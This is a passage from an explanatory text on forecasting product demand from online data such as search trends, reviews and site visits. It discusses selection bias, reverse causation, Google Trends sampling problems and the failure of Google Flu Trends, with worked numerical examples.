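### Comparing the sources

The sources differ in how close they are to a purchase, how many customers they cover and who can get the data.

| Source | Closeness to purchase | Coverage | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to the seller's site | Often before an order, sometimes by months | Most of the door maker's buyers | The seller |
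| Forum posts | Before or after a purchase | A small minority of customers | Mostly public |
| Reviews | Usually after the reviewer's own purchase | Buyers who choose to write | Mostly public |
| Comments and shares | Often unrelated to a purchase | People who follow or discuss the brand | Partly public |
| Paid advertising measures | After the seller starts a campaign | People who see the adverts | The advertiser |

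The main weakness of posts is that they cover only a small share of users. Geva and colleagues cite industry reports that only about 10% of users actively participate in typical social media sites, and that 1% write most of the content. By contrast, about 80% of the door maker's buyers had made an identifiable visit to its site. A company's own site data also exclude other brands' customers, although they can include automated visits.

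A company can read what people post publicly about its rivals, whose site visits it cannot see. But these posts cost more to use than search data. Geva and colleagues estimate that simple monitoring tools cost a few thousand dollars a year and more elaborate ones tens of thousands. Platforms can also change what data they make available. For the car brands in their study, free search data improved forecasts about as much as forum mentions and sentiment together. A carmaker forecasting a rival's sales would therefore do well to try search data first and pay for forum data only if it improves the forecast further.

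## Who is counted, and does the activity cause the sales or the sales the activity?

Online data cover only people who left a trace online, but a forecast has to cover everyone who buys. This can cause selection bias, the error that arises when the people or products a forecaster observes differ from those whose demand the forecaster wants to predict. Online activity can also mislead a forecaster because some people search only after buying, and advertising can raise searches and sales at the same time.

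### Buyers who leave little trace

*Decomposing the Impact of Advertising* (Hu, Du and Damangir, 2014) cites two surveys by the market research firm J.D. Power. In the 2012 survey, 79% of US new-vehicle buyers researched their purchase online, and in the 2008 survey, 84% of those who shopped online relied on search engines. If both shares had applied in the same year, about two thirds of buyers would have appeared in search data. The other third may well differ from them, for example because older people may be less likely to look for products online.

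Missing some buyers harms a forecast only when their purchases don't rise and fall with everyone else's, which is often the case with company fleets. Suppose a car model sells 3,000 units a month, 1,000 of them to private buyers who search first and 2,000 to companies that don't. If searches and private sales both rise by 10%, total sales rise by 100 cars, or 3.3%. A regression on total sales will estimate this weaker relationship, and its forecasts will work as long as the mix of customers stays the same. If private buyers later make up half of sales, the same 10% rise in searches will accompany a 5% rise in total sales, and the forecast will be too low. And if a rental firm orders 500 extra cars in one contract, sales will rise by 17% without any change in searches.

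A carmaker knows its large customers and when their contracts end, so it can avoid part of this problem by forecasting fleet orders separately, but an outsider with only total registrations can't.

Loyal customers also leave few traces online. Someone who gets a new Golf from the same dealer every three years has little to look up. Von Graevenitz and colleagues assume that people who buy a product regularly have no need to search, so their model has to account for this demand through past sales.

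### Missing products and missing stock

Studies also leave out some products. From 486 German car models, von Graevenitz and colleagues dropped those without search data and another 99 with a short sales history, which left 205. Judging from their summary statistics, the monthly records they left out averaged about 915 registrations, compared with 1,429 for those they kept. Hu and colleagues studied only 21 cars, the five or six best-selling models in each of four segments of the US market. All 21 were on sale throughout the period from January 2004 to July 2012, so the sample contains no new launches or failed models.

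It is hard to tell whether studying popular cars makes searches look more or less useful for predicting sales. Popular cars have a less noisy search index, which helps, but their sales histories are long and fairly steady, which leaves less for searches to add. Either way, a result for the Honda Accord may not apply to a car that went on sale last month.

Stock limits can hide a real relationship between searches and demand. Suppose a dealer group receives 100 cars a month. The search index rises from 50 to 60 and then to 70, and the number of people who want the car rises from 100 to 120 and then to 140. Sales stay at 100, so a regression of sales on searches will show no effect. When the factory doubles its deliveries, a forecast based on that regression will be too low. Customers on the waiting list may also keep searching for news of their car, which raises the index without adding demand.

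### Who writes reviews

Selection is easiest to see in product reviews. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The polarity of online reviews*, collected more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. On most platforms, most ratings were at the positive end of the scale, some were at the negative end and a few were in the middle. Using the reviews, experiments and surveys, they confirmed that people with extreme opinions are more likely to write a review, and that this makes the ratings less informative.

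In an invented example, 1,000 people buy a kettle. Of these, 200 would give it five stars, 700 three stars and 100 one star, an average of 3.2. If 10% of the people with extreme opinions write a review but only 1% of those in the middle do, the shop gets 20 five-star, 7 three-star and 10 one-star reviews, which average 3.5. The maker then fixes a small fault, and the 700 people in the middle would now give the kettle four stars. Average satisfaction rises by 0.7 stars, but the average review rises by only 0.2. A forecaster who relies on the ratings would miss most of the improvement.

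The mix of reviewers can change with the day of the week. *The weekend effect in online reviews* (Bayerl, 2025) analysed 400 million reviews on 33 platforms. At weekends, the share of five-star ratings was 3% lower in relative terms, and the share of ratings with one to three stars was 6% higher. The difference remained after controlling for product quality, and it seems to arise mainly because different people write reviews at weekends. If a product gets 60% five-star ratings on weekdays, this effect would lower the share to about 58% at weekends, which could cause a model that uses daily ratings to predict a fall in demand every Saturday.

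Early buyers are another unusual group. Schaer and colleagues cite research in which early buyers' reviews were systematically too positive, partly because these buyers want different things from a product than later buyers do. So ratings can fall after launch simply because later buyers have started to write reviews.

Some reviewers aren't customers. Schaer and colleagues also describe a study by Mayzlin and co-authors (2014) that found evidence of fake hotel reviews on Tripadvisor, positive ones by owners and negative ones by competitors. Removing fake reviews from the data may not improve a forecast, because a fake review that is still online can put off real guests and so reduce sales.

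Columbia Business School, where Netzer teaches, reports that the researchers advise consumers to pay more attention to the number of reviews than to the ratings, because the number seems to reflect people's preferences better. This is another reason for forecasters to try volume before sentiment.

### Three reasons to search for a car

Search data have no ratings to reveal who is typing, so von Graevenitz and colleagues built a model of the reasons people search. They divide searches for a product into three parts:

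total search = search before a purchase + search after a purchase + search from general interest

Google publishes only the total. A forecaster wants the first part, since only these people are about to buy. In a simplified version with one lag, sales depend on it as follows:

sales this month = a + b × search before a purchase + c × sales last month + error

Here b is the effect the researchers want to measure, and c represents repeat buyers and other slow-moving demand. They assume that search after a purchase comes from recent buyers, and that general interest depends on how well people know the brand:

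search after a purchase = d × sales last month

search from general interest = f × interest in the brand

Search before a purchase is the total minus these two parts. Substituting this into the sales equation gives:

sales this month = a + b × total search + (c − b × d) × sales last month − b × f × interest in the brand + error

Everything on the right side of the equation can now be measured, at least roughly. The equation also shows why regressing sales on total search alone gives the wrong value for b. If last month's sales were high, many owners are searching now, and sales this month are usually high too. A regression that leaves out past sales attributes this persistence to search, so b is normally too large. General interest biases b in the opposite direction. When a film makes a sports car famous, total search rises but sales hardly change, so b is too small unless the regression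 allows for interest in the brand. The two errors could partly cancel out, but not reliably.

The coefficient on past sales, c − bd, also needs careful interpretation. If b is 2, c is 0.6 and d is 0.1, the coefficient is 0.4. If owners search more, so that d is 0.4, it falls to −0.2, even though past customers are as loyal as before.

Von Graevenitz and colleagues measure interest in the brand by searches for the manufacturer's name. This avoids long lists of excluded words such as "repair", which researchers must update as people change how they search. But someone who types "Volkswagen" may also be about to buy one, so the measure includes some of the searches it is supposed to separate out. Owners also search for reasons unrelated to last month's sales, such as a recall. These searches add noise to the total, which still biases the estimate of b towards zero.

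### When the owners do the searching

In this invented example, nobody searches before buying a car, and every buyer searches once in the month after buying, perhaps to find out how to connect a phone. The dealer sold 90 cars in the month before the table begins.

| Month | Cars sold | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 |
| 2 | 120 | 100 |
| 3 | 130 | 120 |
| 4 | 120 | 130 |
| 5 | 100 | 120 |
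| 6 | 80 | 100 |
| 7 | 70 | 80 |
| 8 | 80 | 70 |

Searches have a correlation of only 0.08 with the following month's sales. Their correlation with sales in the same month is 0.74, because sales change slowly and each month's searches equal the previous month's sales. A researcher could easily mistake this higher figure for a useful signal. The dealer also learns nothing new from the searches, since the 120 searches in month 3 only repeat the number of cars sold in month 2.

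In reverse causation, sales cause the online activity. Delivery times make this harder to detect in registration data. A customer who has to wait eleven weeks for an ordered car may spend many evenings searching for information about it. These searches come after the purchase but before the registration, so they look like a leading indicator of registrations. The carmaker gains nothing from them because it has already recorded the order.

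Controlling for past sales also doesn't remove searches that owners make in the same month they buy. If someone registers a car on 3 June and looks for the manual on 5 June, monthly data show a search and a sale in June, and May's sales explain neither. Weekly data reduce this problem.

### The scrappage subsidies of 2009

Von Graevenitz and colleagues also looked for an event that gave buyers a new reason to search without affecting owners and fans. They used the subsidies that Germany and the UK introduced in 2009 for people who scrapped an old car and bought a new one. Researchers call such an event a natural experiment because it changes one thing from outside, somewhat like a laboratory experiment.

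In early January 2009, the German government announced the details of a scheme that gave buyers €2,500 towards a new car if they scrapped one more than nine years old. German newspapers had first reported the idea in October 2008. By March, car sales were 40% higher than a year before, and the government added €3.5 billion to the original €1.5 billion, making the total enough for two million cars. The British scheme was less generous, and manufacturers had to match the government's contribution.

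The German press called the subsidy the "Abwrackprämie", a word that people rarely used for anything else. Von Graevenitz and colleagues counted searches that combined this word with a manufacturer's name and, in the UK, searches with the word "scrappage". Someone who types "Opel Abwrackprämie" is probably thinking about buying an Opel, so this index is a much clearer sign of intention to buy than searches for a car's name.

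The subsidy also made cars cheaper, so sales would have risen even if nobody had searched online. If the regression left out the subsidy, it would attribute sales caused by the €2,500 to ordinary searches. The researchers therefore added the scrappage searches as a separate variable.

The experiment is useful but imperfect. All buyers with an old enough car became eligible at once, in the middle of a financial crisis, so there is no comparable group without the subsidy. People who bought in February were owners by March and could add to the post-purchase searches. People with cars more than nine years old may search differently from the average buyer, so the effect in 2009 may differ from that in a normal year.

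### Trends and shocks that affect every car

Searches for a car might rise for five years because more people use their phones to look things up, while sales rise over the same period because the company opens more dealerships. In a simple regression, each month of growth in both would still count as further evidence of a link.

Trends can also hide a real link between searches and sales. In the German data, registrations of a car model were on average 78 lower than in the same month a year earlier, while the search index was 0.6 points higher. If searches and sales move together from month to month but diverge over the years, a regression that ignores the long-term trends will underestimate the relationship.

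Von Graevenitz and colleagues subtracted the figure for the same period a year earlier from every value, which removes the usual seasonal pattern. They then modelled changes in registrations while allowing for a long-run relationship with searches. Their tests indicated such a relationship in both countries.

Shocks that affect all products cause a different error. When the financial crisis began, people probably searched less for most cars and bought fewer of them. With 205 models in the data, a simple regression treats this one event as 205 separate pieces of evidence that searches predict sales. A change in Google's algorithm can also shift all the search series at once.

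The remedy is to add the average sales and average searches of all the models in each period to the regression. Suppose searches for the Golf fall by 10% in a month when searches for all cars fall by 10%. Interest in the Golf has not fallen relative to other cars, so its searches give no reason to expect unusually low Golf sales. If searches for the Golf fall by only 2%, the regression can test whether its sales also do better than average.

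These corrections changed the results substantially. In the seasonally adjusted German data, a simple regression gave 2.4 more registrations for each extra point on the search index, which was not significantly different from zero, while the researchers' preferred method gave 24. In the UK, the simplest regression gave 1.9 registrations per point, which seasonal adjustment alone reduced to 0.6. The preferred method gave 0.3. That method also estimates a separate relationship for each car before averaging them, so common shocks aren't the only reason for the differences.

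Using the averages to forecast sales of a single model would first require a forecast for the whole market, because nobody knows in May what average sales will be in June.

### Estimates for Germany and the UK

The German estimates use monthly data from 2004 to 2014 for the 205 models, of which the main regressions include 200. The British estimates use weekly data from 2004 to 2011 for 226 models. The table shows how many more registrations of a car went with a one-point rise in its search index. The short-run figure is for the same month or week, and the long-run figure is the researchers' estimate for a lasting rise.

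| Variables besides past sales | Germany, short run | Germany, long run | UK, short run | UK, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for the car | 20.6 | 43.1 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Also searches for the brand | 25.1 | 46.5 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Also scrappage searches | 22.8 | 34.5 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

As expected, adding brand searches raises the estimates, because general interest had been pulling them down, and adding scrappage searches lowers them. Von Graevenitz and colleagues conclude that the data contain the biases their model predicts. But most of the changes are small compared with the uncertainty. The short-run estimates have standard errors of about 5 in Germany and 0.13 in the UK, where adding brand searches changed the unrounded estimate by only 0.004. In Germany, the coefficient on brand searches was positive, most likely because many of the people searching for the brand were buyers.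 The model implies a negative coefficient if only fans search for the brand.

The researchers calculate that a rise of one standard deviation in the seasonally adjusted index predicts 16.5% more sales in Germany and 4% more in the UK. But these figures match the standard deviations of the unadjusted index, which are much larger. With the standard deviations of the adjusted index, the increases are about 9% and 2%.

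The long-run effect is less certain. When the researchers calculated it for each German car and then averaged the results, they got 92 registrations per point instead of 34.5. A few cars with extreme values can badly distort such an average. In one version of the British model, this average was −91, while another method gave about 3.

The relationship also varies widely between cars. Among the ten best-selling models in Germany, the short-run estimate ranged from 157 more registrations per point for the Volkswagen Touran to 236 fewer for the Mercedes A-Class. In 2012, Mercedes replaced the A-Class with a very different-looking car meant to attract younger customers. Searches rose much more than sales, probably because many of the people searching were just curious. A forecaster who applied the average relationship to this launch would have wrongly expected a sales boom.

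The study is good evidence that searches and sales of individual cars are linked beyond trends, seasons and shocks to the whole market. It is weaker evidence that searches come first, because the short-run estimates use searches from the same month or week, and some of those searches could still come from new owners. The much smaller effect in the weekly data fits this explanation, though the two markets differ in other ways. All the estimates describe the data used to fit the model, so they don't measure how much searches would improve a forecast.

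### Advertising as a common cause

A television advert can make one person look up a car and persuade another to go straight to a dealer. Searches and sales then both rise, even if the searches caused none of the sales. Hu and colleagues tried to separate these effects using monthly data on sales, Google searches and advertising for the 21 American cars in their study.

They treat sales as the number of interested shoppers multiplied by the share who buy. If 10,000 people are interested in a car and 5% buy it, sales are 500. Advertising can raise either the number of interested shoppers or the share who buy. To estimate interest, they use two search indices for each car, one from Google's category for vehicle shopping and one from its broader category for cars.

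Advertising raised both the number of interested shoppers and the share of them who bought. On average, 10% more spending in a month went with about 0.3% more interested shoppers and 0.4% more sales, so the share who bought rose by about 0.1%. A forecaster who looked only at the number of searches would miss part of the advertising's effect.

Other things being equal, the share of interested people who bought also fell as their number rose. This happened for all 21 cars, and the fall was statistically significant for 18. If everything else stayed the same, 10% more interested shoppers meant about 5% more sales for the average compact saloon and less than 1% more for the average midsize SUV. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that keen buyers look up a car anyway, while an advertising campaign brings in people who are only mildly interested.

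Past sales can also affect advertising. For six of the ten SUVs, higher sales in one month led to significantly more advertising in the next, while for seven of the eleven saloons they led to less. An SUV that sells well can therefore get more advertising, which raises both searches and sales a month later. Searches would then help to predict sales in a Granger test even if they had no effect on sales.

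The economy can push searches and sales in opposite directions. For many of the cars studied, people searched more when consumer confidence was low, perhaps because worried buyers compare more carefully before spending. A rise in searches during a recession may therefore come from hesitation.

Hu and colleagues found no significant effect of the previous month's sales on searches, which counts against reverse causation. However, they had already removed many owners' searches by excluding words such as "repair", and their test could not detect an effect within the same month. In studies that use only the car's name as the search term, such as that of von Graevenitz and colleagues, sales could still be causing some of the searches.

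Their forecasting test is particularly relevant because the model without searches already included advertising, petrol prices and consumer confidence. They estimated both models on 91 months of data and tested them on the last 12. The errors are in logarithms of sales, so an error of 0.2 is roughly 20%.

| Segment | Error without searches | Error with searches | Reduction | Cars with a lower error |
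|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact SUVs | 0.249 | 0.210 | 16% | 3 of 5 |
| Midsize SUVs | 0.138 | 0.125 | 9% | 2 of 5 |
| Compact saloons | 0.246 | 0.235 | 4% | 4 of 6 |
| Midsize saloons | 0.218 | 0.204 | 6% | 4 of 5 |

Searches reduced the average error in all four segments, so they seem to contain some information that the advertising budget does not. The result is less consistent for individual cars. The error fell for 13 of the 21, and 21 coin tosses would give at least 13 heads about 19% of the time. The test also covers only one 12-month period and doesn't include a comparison with exponential smoothing.

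### When prediction is enough

A forecaster could argue that the cause doesn't matter. If searches rise before sales, a factory can order more engines without knowing whether the searches caused the sales or an advert caused both.

Ebbes, Papies and van Heerde (2011) give a good statistical argument for this view in *The sense and non-sense of holdout sample validation*. They studied models with an endogenous variable, one that is correlated with causes of sales the model leaves out. Correcting for this correlation gives a better estimate of the variable's own effect, but the uncorrected model forecasts better if the same correlation exists in the test data.

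Suppose every advertising campaign raises the search index by 10 points and sales by 200 cars, but the searches themselves cause no sales. An uncorrected regression estimates 20 cars per point, while one corrected to isolate the effect of searching estimates zero. When the next campaign raises the index by 10 points, the uncorrected model correctly forecasts 200 extra cars and the corrected model forecasts none. The production planner should therefore use the uncorrected model, but the marketing manager should not, because it implies that any trick that gets people to search for the car would sell 20 cars per point.

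A forecaster who only watches the signal therefore doesn't need to know whether it causes sales, as long as whatever links the two stays the same. For example, a tyre supplier that uses searches to forecast a carmaker's sales doesn't need to know this if the carmaker keeps advertising in the same way.

Knowing that searches and sales rise together is not enough to forecast sales when advertising changes. Suppose a carmaker replaces its usual campaign with a competition in which people have to look up the car's name to win a holiday. The search index rises by 10 points, which used to go with 200 extra sales, so the factory builds 200 more cars. Sales rise by only 40, leaving 160 cars too many. Adding the advertising budget to the model would not prevent this if the competition cost as much as the old campaign. A planner who knew why searches used to go with sales would at least have been suspicious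 of the forecast.

The forecast can also fail when the seller acts on the signal. Suppose configurator visits for one variant fall from 500 to 400 a month, which in the past meant that orders would fall from 50 to 40. The carmaker notices the drop and offers a discount, and orders stay at 50. Orders would have fallen without the discount, but the data now contain a fall in visits with no fall in orders. If this happens often and the model has no information about discounts, it will come to give visits little or no weight. The company might then stop using a signal that had been working well.

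A poor signal can also look accurate because the company acted on it. If configurator data suggest that 30% of customers want red, the factory may paint 30% of its cars red. Dealers will sell most of them eventually, some at a discount and some to people who wanted blue but didn't want to wait. The sales figures will then show about 30% red whether or not the forecast was right. The risk is particularly relevant to a maker like SEAT, which builds cars for stock.

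A company can limit both problems by recording its own discounts, campaigns and production changes alongside the online data, and by running experiments. Ebbes and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to estimate an effect correctly test their model on data in which the variable is not linked to hidden causes. A carmaker could create such data by advertising in 20 of its 40 sales regions, chosen at random, and then compare searches and sales between the two groups. To test a configurator forecast, it could adjust the colour mix in 20 random regions, keep the old plan in the others, and compare how long the cars stay in stock and how large the discounts are.

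## Why do relationships that once held stop holding?

If a carmaker has received one order for every 30 configurator visits in the past, a forecast from visits assumes that the ratio will still be about 30 next year. The ratio can change because the website starts counting visits differently, or because buyers start comparing fewer cars before they order. Both changes cause the same forecast errors. If only the counting has changed, the carmaker can sometimes correct them by converting the old figures to the new method, but if buyers have changed, it has to wait for new data.

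Downloading search data for an old period again can often show a forecaster whether people are searching differently or Google has changed how it measures searches. The searches people made in 2022 can't change, so if the new figures for that year differ from a saved copy by more than the usual random noise, Google has changed the measurement.

### Samples, zeros and new peaks

Google calculates its index from a random sample of searches. It stores the answer to each request for up to a day and draws a new sample after midnight UTC, so the same request returns different numbers the next day (Djorno, Santillana and Yang, 2025, *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*). If a sample contains k searches for a term, the typical random error is roughly 1 ÷ √k of the true value. That is 1% for a brand with 10,000 searches in the sample, but 20% for a variant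 with 25. The variant's index could be 50 in one download and 60 in the next.

Rounding hides small movements when a car's index is only 2 or 3, and a new peak rescales all the earlier values. Suppose the dealer group's search index stands at 60, and a product launch then sets a peak 1.5 times as high as the old one. In the next download, the old 60 becomes 40. The group's equation adds 0.5 orders per index point, so unless the group re-estimates it, the new download would lower the forecast by 10 orders solely because of the rescaling. Changes of scale are hard to avoid in long weekly series. Schaer and colleagues report that Google limited weekly data to five years per download, so a longer history has to combine several samples and scales.

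Google reports 0 for rare terms and keeps the threshold secret. Djorno and colleagues downloaded data for the same 161 flu-related terms in 52 places in the US six times in early 2024. Zeros made up 64% of the values downloaded on 11 February, 84% two weeks later and 87% on 21 April. Because the data go back to 2004, the downloads covered almost entirely the same weeks, so changes in people's behaviour can't explain the jump. The researchers suspect that Google updated its algorithm.

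Some changes affect only new data. Djorno and colleagues cite Myburgh (2022), who found that after a new sampling method in January 2022, the search data Google provides to health researchers was no longer comparable with data from earlier months. Downloading the 2021 data again would not reveal such a break. Comparing unrelated search terms is a better check. If searches for cars, kettles and tax forms all jump in the same month, the cause is probably a change in how Google produces the data.

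### How a different sample can reverse a conclusion

Researchers studying the same search term could work with quite different histories, because Google Trends data can differ from one download to the next. In *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models*, Medeiros and Pires (2021) compared several downloads of monthly searches for "GDP growth" from 2009 to 2019. The correlations between three downloads ranged from 0.50 to 0.56 in Brazil and from 0.52 to 0.66 in the US.

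That much noise can determine whether a study finds a significant relationship. Suppose the true search share for a product has a correlation of 0.4 with sales over 36 months. If two downloads of the search data have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, half the variance in each is noise, and the correlation with sales falls to about 0.4 × √0.5 = 0.28. With 36 observations, a correlation below about 0.33 is not significant at the 5% level, so a researcher could miss the relationship but find it in data downloaded on another day. Medeiros and Pires also warn that a chance fluctuation can make an irrelevant search term look useful.

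Their remedy is to average downloads from different days. If single downloads have a correlation of r with each other, two averages of n downloads each should have a correlation of:

n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r = 0.5, averages of seven downloads have a correlation of 0.875, and it takes nineteen downloads to reach 0.95. Medeiros and Pires did slightly better with seven, getting correlations of 0.92 in Brazil and 0.95 in the US. In the sales example, averaging seven downloads would raise the correlation with sales from 0.28 to 0.37, which is significant.

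They also tested the effect on predictions by estimating daily cases of severe respiratory illness in Brazil in 2020 from searches alone. The root mean squared error ranged from 901 to 1,341 cases across the eight individual downloads, and was 889 when they used the average of all eight. For deaths, one download gave a slightly lower error than the average (144 against 149), but nobody could have known in advance which one it would be.

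Averaging repeated downloads matters much less for popular terms. Schaer and colleagues report that D'Amuri and Marcucci never saw a correlation below 0.99 between downloads of the searches they used to forecast US unemployment. For rare terms, averaging is slow because Google provides only one new sample a day. Seven downloads take a week, which is a long wait for someone making weekly forecasts. Averaging also can't recover searches that Google reports as 0 every day.

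### Cleaning the data first

Djorno and colleagues reduced the number of zeros by combining terms before Google applies its threshold. In Tennessee, 96% of the values for "cold virus" were zeros, as were 63% for "high fever" and 86% for "symptoms of pneumonia". Adding up the three downloaded series still left 60% zeros, but asking Google for searches containing any of the three terms left 40%, because the combined searches exceeded the threshold more often.

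They clustered search terms whose series rise and fall together. They then smoothed the series, using only past values so that no future information leaked into the forecasts, and removed long-term trends. They tested this approach by predicting weekly US flu hospitalisations from October 2022 to April 2024, using an ARIMA model without search data as the benchmark. The table shows each search model's squared error divided by the benchmark's, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

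| Search data | Whole US | Average of states |
|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | 1.54 | 1.22 |
| Combined terms | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Also smoothed | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Also without trends | 0.42 | 0.76 |

Search data improved the forecasts only after it was cleaned, and made them worse when left unprocessed. Most of the national gain came from combining search terms. Djorno and colleagues describe the ratio of 0.42 as a 58% reduction in error, but the ratio compares squared errors. The typical error fell by about 35% nationally (1 − √0.42) and 13% in the states.

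The statistical evidence is less clear than these figures suggest. For the states, the improvement was highly significant, but the test treated 4,080 weekly errors as independent even though flu spreads through neighbouring states at the same time. Nationally, one test found no significant difference, while a one-sided Diebold–Mariano test gave a p-value of 0.044, which would be about 0.09 in a two-sided test. The models with raw and cleaned data also selected their search terms by different rules, so noise may not be the only reason the raw data did so badly.

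A company could combine searches for a car's trim levels or for different spellings of its name in the same way. But the flu model used searches from the week it was predicting, so the test doesn't show that cleaning would improve a forecast made six months ahead.

### What Google's new interface changes

In July 2025, Google (2025) announced an API for Trends, which lets software request the data directly. Its main improvement is a scale that stays the same between requests. A forecaster can download only the latest month and add it to the existing series, and a new peak no longer changes the earlier values. This should also remove one of the ways future information can leak into a test and spoil it.

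The interface still doesn't provide absolute search counts. Google announced no changes to sampling or the treatment of rare terms, so forecasters should probably keep averaging downloads. The data also cover only the latest 1,800 days, or about 60 months. In December 2026 that window begins around the start of 2022, so a new user can't test how a model would have performed during the 2008 recession or the first two years of COVID-19. Anyone with access should save each download before the oldest months disappear.

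Few people have access to the Google Trends API. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google To Begin Approving The First Google Trends API Applications* reported that Google would admit a very small number of first testers in mid-September 2025. In August 2026, Google was still inviting applications for a limited test. Everyone else has to use the website. *An easier way to explore Search trends with Gemini* (Kalush, 2026) describes the website's January 2026 redesign. Users can now compare up to eight terms on one scale, but each download is still scaled separately.

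### The rise and fall of Google Flu Trends

The best-documented failure of a search-based forecast is Google Flu Trends, launched in November 2008. It estimated the share of US doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness, one to two weeks before the CDC published its figures.

To choose the search terms, Google counted weekly searches for the 50 million most common queries in the US and tested how well each followed the CDC's national and regional data from 2003 to 2007. The best 45 became the model. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, describe its equation, which in symbols is:

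log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × log(q ÷ (1 − q))

Here p is the share of doctor's visits for flu-like illness, and q is the share of searches that use one of the chosen terms. The equation contains no past flu figures, so an error in one week's estimate did not lead to a correction in the next.

Among 50 million candidate search terms, many could match the flu season by chance. Google's engineers removed some of these by hand, such as searches for high school basketball. They also held out one season and found that the model fitted it about as well as the others. But every season in the data was an ordinary winter epidemic, so this test could not show how well the model would work in any other kind of outbreak.

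In spring 2009, a new H1N1 flu strain spread through the US. According to Cook and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, the correlation between the Google Flu Trends model's estimates and the CDC's figures fell from 0.91 before the pandemic to 0.29 in its first wave. Google updated the model that September, using about 160 search terms and data from the first months of the pandemic. The updated model did well in the autumn wave but badly in the winter of 2012/13. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared the peaks.

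| Wave | Observed share of visits at the peak | Google's estimated peak |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Autumn 2009 | 7.7% | 7.1% |
| Winter 2012/13 | 6.1% | 10.6% |

The 2012/13 estimate also peaked three weeks late. In New York City, it reached 12.7%, while the observed peak was 5.9%. The estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011, so the problem was not limited to one winter.

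Correlation alone would not have revealed the problem. In 2012/13, the estimated epidemic was 2.7 times as large as the real one, but the R² between estimates and observations was still 0.90 because both rose and fell with the season.

### Why it failed

Cook and colleagues found that during the 2009 pandemic, people searched less than expected for terms about flu complications, such as bronchitis and pneumonia. These terms had made up 48% of the original model's search volume. The researchers suggest that people may also use different words when they fall ill in summer. Popular new searches such as "swine flu" didn't help, because they had no history of matching earlier seasons.

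The meaning of the official figures also changed. Cook and colleagues cite evidence that people with mild symptoms went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the pandemic. The same number of sick people then made more doctor's visits, so a model based on illness alone would have underestimated the number of visits.

A common explanation for Google's high flu estimates in 2012/13 is that alarming news led healthy people to search for flu. That may have contributed, but it doesn't explain why the estimates were too high for two years. Google had also changed its search engine. In June 2011 it reported that it had begun suggesting related search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could have increased flu searches even if flu itself hadn't increased. Outsiders can't test this properly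 because Google never published the full list of search terms in its model. Olson and colleagues add that the epidemics differed in season, location and patients' ages from those on which Google had built the model.

Google revised the model again in August 2013 and August 2014, and stopped publishing estimates in August 2015. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, found that the last version was not much better than the earlier ones.

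### Adding past cases

Kandula and Shaman also found that Google's estimates were useful once they were corrected with recent official figures. Their random forest combined the estimates with three weeks of CDC data and reduced the squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012/13. This means the typical error fell by about 25% and 55%. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's own first figures, which are incomplete because some doctors report late. Using these corrected estimates also improved flu forecasts up to four weeks ahead in every season and in all but two regions.

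*Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* constantly re-estimates a model that combines Flu Trends with past flu levels. The model's error was 16.0% to 52.7% lower than that of a model using past flu levels alone, depending on how much recent data the researchers used for estimation.

The ARGO model uses individual search terms instead of the finished Google Flu Trends estimate. *Improved Real-Time Influenza Surveillance* applied it in eight Latin American countries, re-estimating it every week on the latest 104 weeks of data. The model penalizes large coefficients and includes past flu activity, which limits the error when news coverage causes a burst of searches. In *Improved state-level influenza nowcasting in the United States*, ARGO outperformed both Flu Trends and a model using past cases alone. That version also used electronic health records, so not all of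 its advantage came from searches.

A much simpler method also beat Flu Trends. In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) predicted each week's share of flu-related doctor's visits by repeating the most recent figure. They argue that simple rules adapt quickly and avoid overfitting. Ben Taieb (2022) objected that they had tested only one time series. Castle, in a commentary on the same article, doubted that simplicity itself makes forecasts more accurate and asked whether adaptability does. The later flu models support Castle's suggestion, since they are complex but adjust to new data every week.

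### What carries over to product demand

A sales forecast that uses searches alone could fail just as Flu Trends did. Suppose a dealer group uses the equation orders = 10 + 1.5 × search index. At an index of 60, it forecasts 100 orders. If Google changes its sampling and the index jumps to 90, the forecast rises to 145. The group's ARX model also relies on past sales, so it adds only 0.5 orders per index point and the same jump raises its forecast by 15. That error will recur every month until the group re-estimates the model.

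Most sales studies use a few product names or ready-made categories, so they are less likely to find chance matches than Google was with 50 million queries. Von Graevenitz and colleagues think that changes in vocabulary also matter less for products, as long as researchers track only searches for the product's name. Words such as "dealer" or "buy online" are less stable because people change where they buy.

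In other ways, product demand is harder to forecast than flu. Flu returns every winter with much the same symptoms, while carmakers replace models, change prices and advertise. Health officials also learn within about two weeks whether an estimate was wrong, but a carmaker that forecasts orders six months ahead has to wait six months. Corrections like the weekly ones that fixed Flu Trends would therefore come much too late to fix a production plan.

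### When buyers behave differently

If owners make up more of the searchers as a product ages, the coefficient on searches should fall over time, but the evidence for this is limited. Schaer and colleagues cite Smith (2016), who found that some coefficients on search data changed from positive to negative. They say it is unclear whether the relationship changed or had been accidental from the start. Smith studied unemployment, so the finding is also weak evidence about products.

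In a test with 78 video games, searches improved forecasts only after the first year, but the coefficient on searches may still have fallen. It could fall from 3 to 1, for example, while forecasts improved, if sales also became less noisy.

SEAT's data show a clearer change. Configurator visits fell 40% from 2018 to 2019 while sales fell 10%, so visits per sale fell by a third (0.6 ÷ 0.9 = 0.67). A forecaster who assumed the 2018 ratio would have predicted far too few sales in 2019. The figures don't show whether buyers compared fewer cars, casual visitors stayed away or SEAT changed how it counted visits.

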